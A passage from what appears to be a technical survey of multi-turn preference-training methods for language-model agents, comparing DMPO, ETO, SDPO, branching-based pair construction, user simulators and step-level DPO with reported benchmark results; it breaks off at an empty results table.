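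Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The agents shopped in WebShop, carried out experiments in the text-based ScienceWorld and did household tasks in ALFWorld. Expert runs served as the preferred trajectories, and the fine-tuned model generated the rejected ones. The tests included a noisy setting, in which some rejected runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words, and a clean setting that excluded those runs.

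These are the average rewards in the noisy setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unseen" tasks are variations that did not appear in training.

| Test set | Llama, DPO | Llama, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
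| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by one or two points out of 100, but the largest difference is a loss for DMPO, on the seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama. Each score averages three random seeds, which captures only part of the uncertainty. The seen ALFWorld test has 140 pass-or-fail tasks, so a score near 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.04 from the choice of tasks alone. Using the same tasks for both methods reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Shi and colleagues also tuned β and γ over wide ranges, and γ is an extra setting that DMPO can tune.

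In the clean setting, with Llama only, DMPO and ETO scored nearly the same on WebShop (0.701 against 0.698) and on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks (0.617 against 0.611). DMPO led clearly only on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, at 0.724 against 0.685. ETO collects new failures in rounds, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the loss.

The ETO scores in this comparison come from a rerun. Song and colleagues originally reported higher ETO scores on ScienceWorld with the same base model, 0.738 on seen tasks and 0.650 on unseen ones, both above DMPO's results. Their WebShop score was lower, at 0.674. Before preference training, their fine-tuned model also scored higher on seen ScienceWorld tasks than the one in the later experiments, 0.674 compared with 0.568. ETO's scores differed more between the two laboratories than the two losses' scores did within one laboratory, so these results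 can't establish that DMPO is better.

Two further experiments better show when the weighting might help. On WebShop, both models did best with a small γ in the noisy setting and a larger one in the clean setting, which fits the idea that discounting protects against noise in late turns. Shi and colleagues also divided the noisy ScienceWorld runs into three groups by maximum length, with equal numbers of pairs, and trained Mistral on each. DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. They attribute this to length normalization, but DMPO also discounts late turns, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

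### Tests by other groups

Ma and colleagues compared the losses more cleanly by training Llama-3.1-8B with ETO and DMPO on the same pairs of conversations. They tested both versions in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters pursue private social goals. ETO averaged 5.45 and DMPO 5.43 over ratings of goal achievement and relationship. The two were also nearly tied with Mistral, where ETO scored 8.30 and DMPO 8.34 on goal achievement when the model talked to itself.

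Ma and colleagues found much larger effects when they used the plain sum on segments of unequal length. The goal score was 8.40 when both segments had three turns. It fell to 7.77 with three preferred turns and one rejected turn, slightly below the model's score of 7.81 before preference training. When the rejected segment was longer, with three rejected turns against one preferred or five against three, the model collapsed and could no longer hold a conversation. They attribute the harm to the leftover partition function. Because the collapse occurred with longer rejected segments, another possible cause is that the extra rejected turns give training more text to make less likely, and a log-ratio has no lower limit.

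Length gaps of this kind arise naturally in tool use. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to ask for missing details before calling a tool and to decline requests that none of its tools can handle. When details are missing, the preferred dialogues include the questions and average 4.1 turns, while the rejected ones skip them and average 2.8. When no tool fits, the preferred dialogues end after one turn and the rejected ones average 2.3.

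Jung and colleagues argue that the longer preferred runs build up large margins just because they have more terms, which makes asking for details look like an easy task and weakens the updates that teach it. DMPO's weights do not fully prevent this. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 1.47 for a run of two turns, 2.79 for five and 4.65 for ten. Jung and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the total for its run, so that they add up to 1. They also subtract a fixed margin inside the sigmoid, which keeps the updates larger until the gap between the two runs exceeds that margin.

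They tested the parts separately with Llama-3-8B on a Korean benchmark. The plain sum scored 0.806 for asking about missing details, and DMPO's weights scored 0.778. Dividing by the total raised this to 0.833, and adding the margin raised it to 0.917. These scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of 36 cases. If so, DMPO's weights got one fewer case right than the plain sum, and the full method got four more. Each result comes from a single training run.

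Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from DMPO's weights to the benchmark, which supplies the correct history before each turn. An early mistake therefore cannot spoil later turns, so putting extra weight on early turns helps little. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on live dialogues.

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, handle runs of unequal length differently, by matching each step of the preferred run with a similar step of the rejected run and keeping the matches in order. They then average the DPO losses of the matched pairs. Adding this loss to trajectory-level DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 61.6% to 76.0% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several searches, and from 21.3% to 36.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

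These gains are far larger than any DMPO showed over DPO. They probably have little to do with length, because Truong and colleagues allowed at most three turns during training. More direct feedback on individual steps is a likelier explanation. This method is also a heuristic, because the matched steps usually follow different states and so their partition functions do not cancel.

### Dividing by tokens

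DMPO's T counts turns regardless of their length, so a turn of 400 tokens still adds 20 times as many token log-ratios as a turn of 20. Many implementations of ordinary DPO instead adjust for token length by replacing the summed log-ratio of a reply with its mean per token. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits this variant, LN-DPO, to Ahrabian and colleagues. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes training with the mean log-ratio and β = 5.

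The β of 5 multiplies a mean over tokens, so it isn't directly comparable to the usual 0.1, which multiplies a sum. For a 50-token reply, 5 times the mean equals 0.1 times the sum, but for a 500-token reply it equals only 0.01 times the sum. Token normalization therefore gives longer replies a smaller effective β.

The *Limite 1B* report justifies the change by noting that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length instead of quality. This can happen during training, but it does not apply to the exact solution, as the database example showed with runs of different lengths. *DPO Unchained* (2025) justifies the change separately using the theory of human choice, arguing that people judge whole replies while the model's probability is a product over tokens.

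The evidence for single replies is mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own weighted loss significantly hurt results on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to a lower effective β and a shift from maximizing total reward to maximizing average reward per token. Retuning β could address the lower effective β but not the change in objective. That change could matter a great deal for an agent, because a short failure and a long success can have similar averages.

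### Choosing among the losses

The plain masked sum is a sensible default when observations are repeatable and every run continues to its end. If it performs badly, it makes sense to examine the rejected runs before changing the loss. In Shi and colleagues' Llama experiments on seen ScienceWorld tasks, replacing DPO with DMPO on noisy data raised the score from 0.601 to 0.619, and training DMPO on clean data instead raised it to 0.724. Discarding runs that end in loops is easy to automate. Cutting off the loop and keeping the rest is riskier, because when a run stops early, the value of its last state stays in the formula.

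When nearly all the failures contain loops and discarding them would leave too little data, discounting is worth trying. In the 20-turn example, the 15 repeated turns carry 75% of the rejected run's weight in the plain sum, 45% under DMPO with γ = 0.9 and 3% with γ = 0.5. Discounting also reduces the weight of genuine late mistakes. With γ = 0.5, the final answer in the three-turn train dialogue has a weight of 0.14, so DMPO would be a poor choice if the model usually asks the right questions and then misreads the refund rules.

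If the preferred runs are consistently longer or consistently shorter, plotting each pair's margin against its difference in turns during training can help reveal whether length is driving the updates. A strong relationship early on suggests that it is, and dividing each run's sum by its total weight is then reasonable to try. β needs to change at the same time, because otherwise the experiment changes the strength of the penalty as well as the loss. For five-turn runs, β = 0.1 with the plain sum corresponds to about 0.18 with DMPO's weights at γ = 0.9, and to 0.5 with weights that add up to 1.

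Normalization has another drawback when both runs begin with the same turns. Identical turns cancel exactly in the plain sum, but under DMPO with γ = 0.9, a shared second turn has weight 0.76 in a five-turn run and 0.63 in a three-turn run. Training therefore raises that turn's probability if the longer run was preferred and lowers it if the shorter one was, although the comparison contains no information about whether the turn was good.

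## Building preference pairs from conversations with the same beginning

The losses above take a pair of runs as given. One can also construct a pair by stopping a conversation at some turn and having the model continue it in different ways. These runs share a prefix, so any difference in how they end comes from what happened after that turn.

### The procedure

1. Pick a turn. In the train dialogue this could be the first one, just after the passenger has asked about a refund.
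2. Keep the state at that turn exactly as it is. For a chat model, this only means using the same text as the prompt. An agent also needs its files, database or shopping basket restored.
3. Sample two or more replies. One might ask whether the passenger took a later train, while another quotes the refund rules at once.
4. Continue each conversation to the end. The model writes its own turns, and a user simulator or the environment supplies the observations.
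5. Score the finished conversations.
6. Mark the reply that led to the higher score as preferred, and train on the two replies from step 3.

The ordinary DPO loss applies to the last step because both replies follow the same state. The later turns determine which reply is labeled as preferred, but the loss does not include them.

### What the shared beginning removes

A reply's Q-value is the average final score over all the continuations that could follow it. The score of one sampled continuation equals the Q-value on average, but may be far from it in a given case. The difference between the scores of two branches is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between their Q-values, as Gao and colleagues point out in deriving their method, REFUEL.

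These Q-values depend on which policy continues the conversations. If the current model continues both branches, the scores show how well each reply works for that model. A database query will look worthless as long as the model misreads the passage it returns. If a stronger model takes over after the branch, the query may look excellent, but the model in training might still be unable to use the passage.

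Two conversations sampled from scratch don't isolate the effect of the reply in this way. Suppose the passenger's second message reveals an easy case half the time and a hard one otherwise. A careful reply succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and a quick reply in 70% and 10%, so the careful reply is 20 points better in both. But the model gives the careful reply in 80% of hard cases and only 20% of easy ones. Across all conversations, the careful reply therefore succeeds 42% of the time and the quick one 58%. If we pair runs at random, the careful reply loses two thirds of the comparisons that have a winner. If we branch after the second message, we compare the two replies on the same case, and the careful one wins 79% of the comparisons that have a winner.

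When two runs share a prefix, every surprise before the branch is the same in both, so those terms cancel in the earlier reward formula. Surprises after the branch still affect the label.

### How often the label is wrong

Suppose one reply leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. If each reply is continued once, the better reply succeeds and the worse one fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The remaining 48% are ties and produce no pair. Of the 52% that produce a pair, 36/52 = 69% are labeled correctly.

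Continuing each branch several times and comparing the success rates gives better labels, but the cost rises quickly:

| Continuations per reply | Comparisons with a winner | Correct labels among these | Continuations per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 73% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 77% | 77% | 10.4 |
| 8 | 86% | 83% | 18.6 |
| 16 | 93% | 90% | 34.5 |

It is often better to compare replies at more branch points than to run more continuations per reply. With 320 continuations, running one per reply covers 160 branch points and gives about 58 correct labels and 26 wrong ones. Running 16 per reply covers 10 points and gives about 8 correct labels and 1 wrong one. If the errors are random and many of the situations are similar, the model should learn more from the larger set. This is less likely to hold when there are few distinct situations or when training passes over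 the same pairs many times. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, so mislabelled pairs have more influence as the model improves.

Repeated continuations are worth the extra compute in one case when a reply rarely succeeds but gets a high score when it does, like opening A in the earlier example. With single continuations, A wins only 25% of its comparisons with B, even from a shared prefix. Averaging four continuations raises this to 68%. REFUEL avoids the problem by fitting the score difference itself.

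The other case is two equally good replies. If both succeed half the time, single continuations still produce a "winner" in half of the comparisons, purely by luck. Adding continuations alone makes this worse, because exact ties become rarer. Requiring a minimum lead helps. With eight continuations per reply and a minimum lead of four successes, 8% of equal pairs are kept. For the replies that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, 17% of pairs are kept, and 97% of those have the right label.

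### Where to branch, and how many times

REFUEL picks the turn to branch from uniformly at random, which is simple and covers the whole conversation, but many turns have little effect on the outcome. If the model succeeds 95% of the time from some state regardless of its next message, two single continuations will have different outcomes in fewer than 10% of cases, and nearly all of those differences are luck. Ma and colleagues have a model locate the mistake in a failed conversation and branch there. Another option is to branch where the model is uncertain, but uncertainty about wording is a poor guide, since a model can give similar probabilities to two phrasings of the same question. Running a few trial continuations is a more direct way to check whether the outcome can still change.

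Sampling often wastes effort on near-identical replies. The 2024 version of *Learning to Clarify*, a paper on clarifying questions described below, notes that two samples from the same prompt may well take the same action. Changing the prompt for one of them would force a difference, but the paper points out that the result would no longer match the DPO objective. It is safer to sample more replies and discard duplicates, judged by what the replies do rather than how they are worded.

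More branches also help when success is rare. If 10% of continuations succeed, two branches contain both a success and a failure 18% of the time, and eight branches do 57% of the time. However, one success and seven failures make seven pairs with the same winner. If that success was lucky, all seven are misleading, so it makes sense to give each state a fixed total weight, however many pairs it produces.

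Agent Q, a web agent, uses tree search, which branches again within each branch. This gives better estimates for early turns, but a full tree with three replies at each of five turns has 243 endings. Trying three alternatives at five points along a single run takes only 15 continuations.

*CollabLLM* (2025), which trains assistants on simulated conversations, reduces computation by limiting how many future turns it simulates. A clarifying question may then get no credit if its benefit comes after the cut-off. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a paper on film recommendation, generates pairs in the same way and then relabels them using a score based on how much a turn reduces uncertainty. Saving the full continuations lets researchers change the scoring later without sampling again.

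### Teaching a model when to ask

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built pairs around the decision whether to ask the user a clarifying question or answer directly. In its database task, AmbigSQL, Gemini Ultra wrote a correct query for 31% of ambiguous requests without a clarifying exchange in the prompt and 77% with one.

Their method is action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). It starts from recorded conversations and treats each recorded assistant reply as preferred. A large model writes a rejected reply that takes the opposite action, for example a direct answer where the person asked a question. During training, ACT keeps updating these pairs:

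- The model in training samples its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it asks or answers.
- If the action differs from the recorded one, the sample becomes the new rejected reply.
- If the action matches, the conversation continues. A simulated user answers any questions until the model attempts a final answer.
- If that answer is good enough, the whole simulated exchange becomes the preferred side. Otherwise it becomes the rejected side.

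The simulated user works from a summary of the person's goal, which Chen and colleagues found more flexible than giving it the target answer.

They removed parts of the method in turn, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and 50 conversations from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The first column below scores the model's choice between asking and answering. The others measure how much the final answer overlaps with the correct one, first over all conversations and then over only those where the model had asked a question.

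| Training | Ask or answer | Final answer | Final answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Fixed pairs, no sampling | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Sampling, no simulated continuation | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Sampling from the current model helped the model most in learning when to ask a question. Continuing the conversation improved this only a little more, but it raised the score after a question by seven points, so it seems to help the model use the reply. The last column covers different conversations for each model, because each asks at different times. Over all conversations, full ACT beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.6 points.

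The advantage also shrinks with more data. On AmbigSQL, ACT produced correct queries 43.6% of the time after training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% for supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the scores were 52.3% and 51.0%, and supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 reached 63.1%. The method looks most useful when conversations are scarce. It doesn't need human labels for the actions, since labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 98.5% of the human ones on PACIFIC and worked nearly as well for training.

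Unlike the general procedure, ACT continues only one side of each pair. The score difference therefore does not estimate a difference in Q-values, and the method relies on the recorded person having chosen correctly whether to ask or answer. Chen and colleagues call this their biggest limitation, because crowdsourced conversations are often noisy. In addition, if the model asks a reasonable question but then gets the answer wrong, the rejected side is the whole exchange, while the preferred side is only the recorded question. Training then lowers the probability of the model's question as well as its wrong answer.

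### Keeping several ways to succeed

A branch point often has more than one good continuation. For example, a shopping agent can find the right charger through a search or through the brand's page. Pairs of successes and failures teach the agent to avoid the failures, but not how to divide its probability between the successes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* that DPO tends to settle on one successful path.

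Direct diversity optimization (DDO) starts from successful runs by an expert model with 122 billion parameters. It restores up to five states spread along each run, and the expert generates up to three different actions at each state. DDO rejects duplicates and actions that the environment can't execute. The expert then continues each branch to the end, and the environment marks the branch as a success or a failure.

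A success and a failure form an ordinary DPO pair. For two successes, DDO sets a target ratio between their probabilities by raising the reference policy's probabilities for the successful branches to the power α and rescaling them to add up to one. With α = 0.5, a 9-to-1 preference for the search over the brand page becomes 3 to 1. The required change in the log-ratio difference is log 3 − log 9 = −1.10. At β = 0.1, the loss trains the predicted chance that the search wins towards σ(−0.11) = 0.473, where DPO would use 1 or 0. The loss stops changing the ratio once it reaches 3 to 1.

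Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI (navigation in a grid), BabaIsAI (a puzzle with changeable rules) and WebShop. The average success rate across the three was 0.66 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.68 after DPO and 0.76 after DDO. Both preference methods used the same branches. The number of distinct successful strategies per attempt fell from 0.36 to 0.31 with DPO and rose to 0.40 with DDO. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful BabyAI run, the DDO model recovered 75.2% of the time and the DPO model 69.7%. The WebShop result is less certain because the rise from 0.26 to 0.36 was measured over only 50 sessions, a difference of 13 versus 18 successful purchases.

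They also tested the branching separately from the loss. For comparison, they sampled successful and failed runs of the same task independently and paired them where the runs first diverged.

| Success rate | BabyAI | BabaIsAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DPO, independent runs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DPO, deliberate branches | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| DDO, independent runs | 0.87 | 0.83 |
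| DDO, deliberate branches | 0.92 | 0.99 |

DPO on pairs from independent runs made the model worse. One likely reason is that independent runs diverge early, so 79.3% of their pairs came from the first fifth of a run, and the final outcome depended on many later choices. With deliberate branching, 56.4% of pairs came from the second half. Branching also needed fewer expert requests per distinct successful run (28.6 compared with 65.3) because it reuses the beginning of each run.

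The labels show whether the expert, rather than the small model, can succeed after an action. The method still produced large gains in these experiments, and replacing the expert with a weaker 35-billion-parameter model lowered BabyAI success from 0.92 to 0.87. The method also has to restore states exactly, and Ko and colleagues exclude environments with random dynamics, which rules out conversations with people.

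### Who plays the user

Most researchers continue conversations with a language model that they have prompted to act as the user. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), such simulators tend to fall back into the role of an assistant and write long, polite, cooperative messages. This is a problem mainly when it raises the score of one branch more than the other, because the preference depends on the difference between the scores. For example, a patient simulator will answer five unnecessary questions about a train journey, even though a real passenger may give up after two.

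*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) provides direct evidence of this from sales. Its main comparison used 374 of 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message from the real history. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about the right level of interest. For those who did not, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% showed signs of weighing up the purchase, compared with 21.9%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Branches that push for a sale would therefore win too many comparisons. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error but mostly moved the error to the customers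 who did buy.

Simulated users can also be harder for an agent than real people are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries carry out retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five runs with a simulated user, and 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five. Chance probably explains part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, since five failures don't prove that a task is impossible. Changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%. The simulated results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average error of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

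Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of user simulator affects training. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO and varied only the simulator. In a study with 283 people on writing tasks, an assistant trained with a role-playing model as the simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no measurable improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. Using a larger simulator helped significantly only when it was fine-tuned. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the user.

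Suh and colleagues also describe role-playing models as nearly deterministic users. This can hide label noise, because continuing a branch eight times with nearly the same user replies makes the label look more reliable than it is. A fine-tuned simulator is the better choice when real conversations are available. Otherwise, testing the trained model with a simulator not used in its training can reveal the problem. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator it was trained with, and the second scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

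## Training on one turn or on a segment of the dialogue

Once two conversations branch from the same point, the loss can cover only the first turn after the branch, a few turns, or everything up to the end.

Training on the whole dialogue lowers the probability of every turn in the failed run, including the good ones. With enough comparisons, this effect on good turns averages out because they also appear in successful runs, as in the earlier database example. With only a few hundred comparisons, a good turn may appear mostly in failed runs by chance.

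Preference pairs that cover only one turn can miss strategies that take several. Suppose a model is haggling over a chair. If it opens with a low offer and raises it slowly, it gets a good price 70% of the time. If it opens low but gives in at the first objection, it succeeds 30% of the time, and if it opens at its target price, 40%. After a low opening, the model raises its offer slowly only one time in five. If one-turn pairs are ranked by letting the model finish the conversation, a low opening succeeds 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% of the time, so the pairs will teach it to open at its target price. A pair that includes the next few turns can show the best strategy, a low opening followed by slow concessions.

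One-turn training can still teach the model to open with a low offer and then concede slowly, if it is done in stages. Pairs taken after a low offer would first teach the slow concessions, and new pairs at the opening would then favour the low offer. But the model has to keep making some low offers in the meantime, and each stage has to be followed by collecting new continuations.

### A benchmark of social goals

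The most direct evidence on segments comes from SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social encounters that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built from 90 scenarios and 40 invented characters. In one scenario, a man is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. The two characters take turns, up to 20 in total, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave.

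GPT-4 then rates each character on seven scales, including how far they achieved their goal (0 to 10) and what happened to the relationship (−5 to 5). When models played the characters, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for goals and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.33 for following social rules and 0.22 for keeping secrets.

Some of the scenarios reward strategies like the one above. On the 20 hardest, people playing with other people scored 6.15 for achieving their goals, while GPT-4 playing with people scored 4.85. Zhou and colleagues describe a bargaining task in which GPT-4, as the buyer, had a target price of $454. It sometimes opened at $454, so any haggling pushed the price above its target, while a human buyer opened at $400.

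### Segment-level DPO

Ma and colleagues developed SDPO for this benchmark. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The model talked to itself and to GPT-4o in 310 training scenarios from *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up to the benchmark. Every conversation with a goal score below 7 counted as a possible failure and went through these steps:

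1. GPT-4o picks the faulty turn, meaning one that matters for the goal and leaves room for improvement.
2. The model continues the conversation five times from just before that turn.
3. The continuation with the highest goal score becomes the preferred run, with the relationship score breaking ties. If it is no better than the original, the pair is discarded.
4. GPT-4o compares the two runs and selects the part of the better one, starting at the branch, that made the difference.
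5. An equally long part of the failed run, starting at the same turn, becomes the rejected segment.
6. The loss is the plain masked sum over the two segments, with β = 0.1.

This produced 1,019 pairs. In 83% of them, step 4 cut off the end of the conversation, which often contains only pleasantries. Of the selected segments, 89% had a length of 3. All the published lengths are odd, which suggests that the lengths include both speakers' messages, so a segment of length 3 probably contains two of the model's turns.

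Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of faulty turn correct in 27.3 cases, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. The resampling is weaker evidence that the turn was at fault, because the best of the five new conversations would beat the original 83% of the time, ignoring ties, even if all six were equally good on average. The true figure would be higher, because the originals were chosen for their low scores.

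The table compares losses that cover different parts of the runs. In self-chat, the trained model plays both characters.

| What the loss covers | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| First turn after the branch (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Segments of length 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Segments of length 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Segments chosen by GPT-4o (SDPO) | 8.56 | 8.13 |
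| Everything after the branch | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| Whole runs sampled separately (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Whole runs sampled separately (DMPO) | 8.28 | 8.00 |

Training on a few turns worked better than training on either one turn or the whole remainder of the dialogue. The separately sampled runs make this more convincing, because their preferred conversations had higher scores than SDPO's, yet training on them produced a weaker model. Ma and colleagues also tracked the probabilities during training and found that one-turn DPO widened the gap between the preferred and rejected replies at the branch but hardly changed it in later turns, so training on the first move did not teach the model the rest of the strategy.

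The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the segment length is less certain. Only 11% of its segments differ in length from the fixed setting of 3, yet the score rises from 8.40 to 8.56. Each figure comes from a single test, and differences between training runs could explain much of this gain. The gain is only 0.03 against GPT-4o.

The gains over whole-run training are smaller when the partner is GPT-4o (0.11 over ETO) than in self-chat (0.27). In self-chat, a model can score higher because its partner has become more cooperative. GPT-4o also located the faults, selected the segments and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's biases.

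In another test, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred continuations in conversations with the fine-tuned model. These conversations scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a self-chat goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 when the model wrote its own. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because the model gave GPT-4-turbo's text a low probability. With GPT-4o as the partner, the gap was much smaller, at 7.90 compared with 7.96.

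### What a segment loss compares

Ma and colleagues justify the loss with the occupancy measure and require segments of equal length so that the partition function cancels. As shown earlier, their equations would give earlier turns in a segment more weight, but the published loss weights all turns equally.

The soft values from the earlier derivation explain the equal weights better. If observations are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, each turn's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Adding these up over a segment leaves only the two ends:

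β · (sum of the log-ratios) = V(state where the segment ends) − V(state where it starts)

Both segments start in the same state, so the value of that state cancels in the comparison. They end in different states, whose values remain. The plain sum is therefore correct if the label reflects which segment ended in the better state, however many turns each one took. For example, if a preferred three-turn segment ends in a state worth 2 and a rejected one-turn segment ends in a state worth 0.5, the correct difference is 1.5.

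SDPO can mislabel segments even when they are equally long, because it labels them by the final scores of the full conversations. If two segments end in equally good states but one conversation goes wrong later, the loss still trains the model to prefer the segment from the other conversation. Having GPT-4o select the segment that made the difference reduces this error if it chooses well. Extending both segments to the end of their conversations removes the problem, because the final rewards replace the values of the states where the segments ended, but the loss then also covers the closing pleasantries.

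### Why training collapsed

Training collapsed when the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the leftover partition function. But in their theory, the partition function is the same constant for every state. If all pairs have lengths of 3 and 1, the omitted term adds the same number inside the sigmoid for every pair. That changes the size of each update but not its direction, so it is unlikely to explain the collapse.

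A simpler explanation is an imbalance between raising and lowering probabilities. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred turns and lowers that of the rejected turns, weighting every turn equally. All turns share some features, such as correct grammar and the format for actions. If the rejected segments are always longer, training lowers the probability of these shared features more often than it raises it, and the model can lose the ability to write a normal turn. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports theoretical findings that DPO also lowers the probability of rejected replies faster than it raises that of preferred ones, which would make the imbalance worse.

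Longer preferred segments have the opposite effect, which resembles extra supervised fine-tuning. With a preferred length of 3 and a rejected length of 1, the model scored 7.77, almost the same as the 7.76 that Ma and colleagues got from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred conversations. Training on everything after the branch also used segments of unequal length but did not collapse, perhaps because the preferred segment was longer in some pairs and the rejected segment in others.

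Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to keep the unequal lengths and add a supervised loss on the preferred turns. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) adds such a loss to stop the probability of expert actions from falling. If the model trained normally with the loss added, the partition function could hardly be the main cause.

### Training on the first wrong step

Errors are easier to locate in mathematics. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, divided each written solution into numbered steps and trained on the first incorrect one. They argue that most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting the whole text also penalizes correct steps.

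The model first solved problems with known answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first error in each solution with a wrong result. The model continued several times from the correct steps before the error, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer was preferred over the erroneous step. A further check removed preferred steps that were wrong despite leading to the right answer. Both steps in a pair follow the same text, so the partition function cancels exactly.

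With 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score on the MATH benchmark from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. A 72-billion-parameter model started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with ordinary DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The benchmark has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and Step-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO is fairly clear only for the larger model. When the smaller model was trained on preferred steps corrected by GPT-4, it scored 55.1%, again slightly worse than with steps it had generated itself.

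These solutions are single replies, with no observations between the steps. In a conversation, the first mistake is harder to define and may not be the one that most affects the outcome. For example, a buyer's first error could be a clumsy greeting, while a later offer decides the price. *CPL* (2024) argues that, even for reasoning, pairs built around first errors explore too few alternatives. It instead weights each pair by the estimated difference in advantage. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives every step a reward. CausalFlow, described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure.

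*GPO* (2025) concentrates training on critical steps and improves on ordinary DPO in all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points. It also proves that if the reference policy's advantages determine the labels, one-step DPO and a simpler objective have the same best policy. The simpler objective raises the log-probability of each sampled step with weight exp(advantage/β). At β = 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.3 gets a weight of about 20. Where all the options are equally good, every weight is 1 and the best policy copies the reference policy.

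### Combining losses at several levels

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, use several units at once. (They are a different group from the one behind REFUEL.) Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), adds three DPO losses to a supervised loss on expert runs:

- The first compares whole runs, with the expert's run preferred.
- The second branches at each step of the expert's run and compares everything that follows. It comes from an earlier method called IPR, and although its name is "step-level", the loss covers the whole remainder.
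- The third compares groups of consecutive actions, such as finding an apple and taking it out of the fridge. The rejected group has the same length and starts in the same state.

HPL scores a group by having the reference policy continue the task five times from the state where the group ends, then averaging the final rewards. This average estimates the end-state value that the segment loss compares, whereas SDPO relies on a single final score for it. HPL uses these group scores to filter the pairs and to order the training from short groups with clear differences to long groups with small differences.

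These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three seeds. InterCode-SQL is a test of answering questions by querying a database.

| Test | Fine-tuned | ETO | IPR | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
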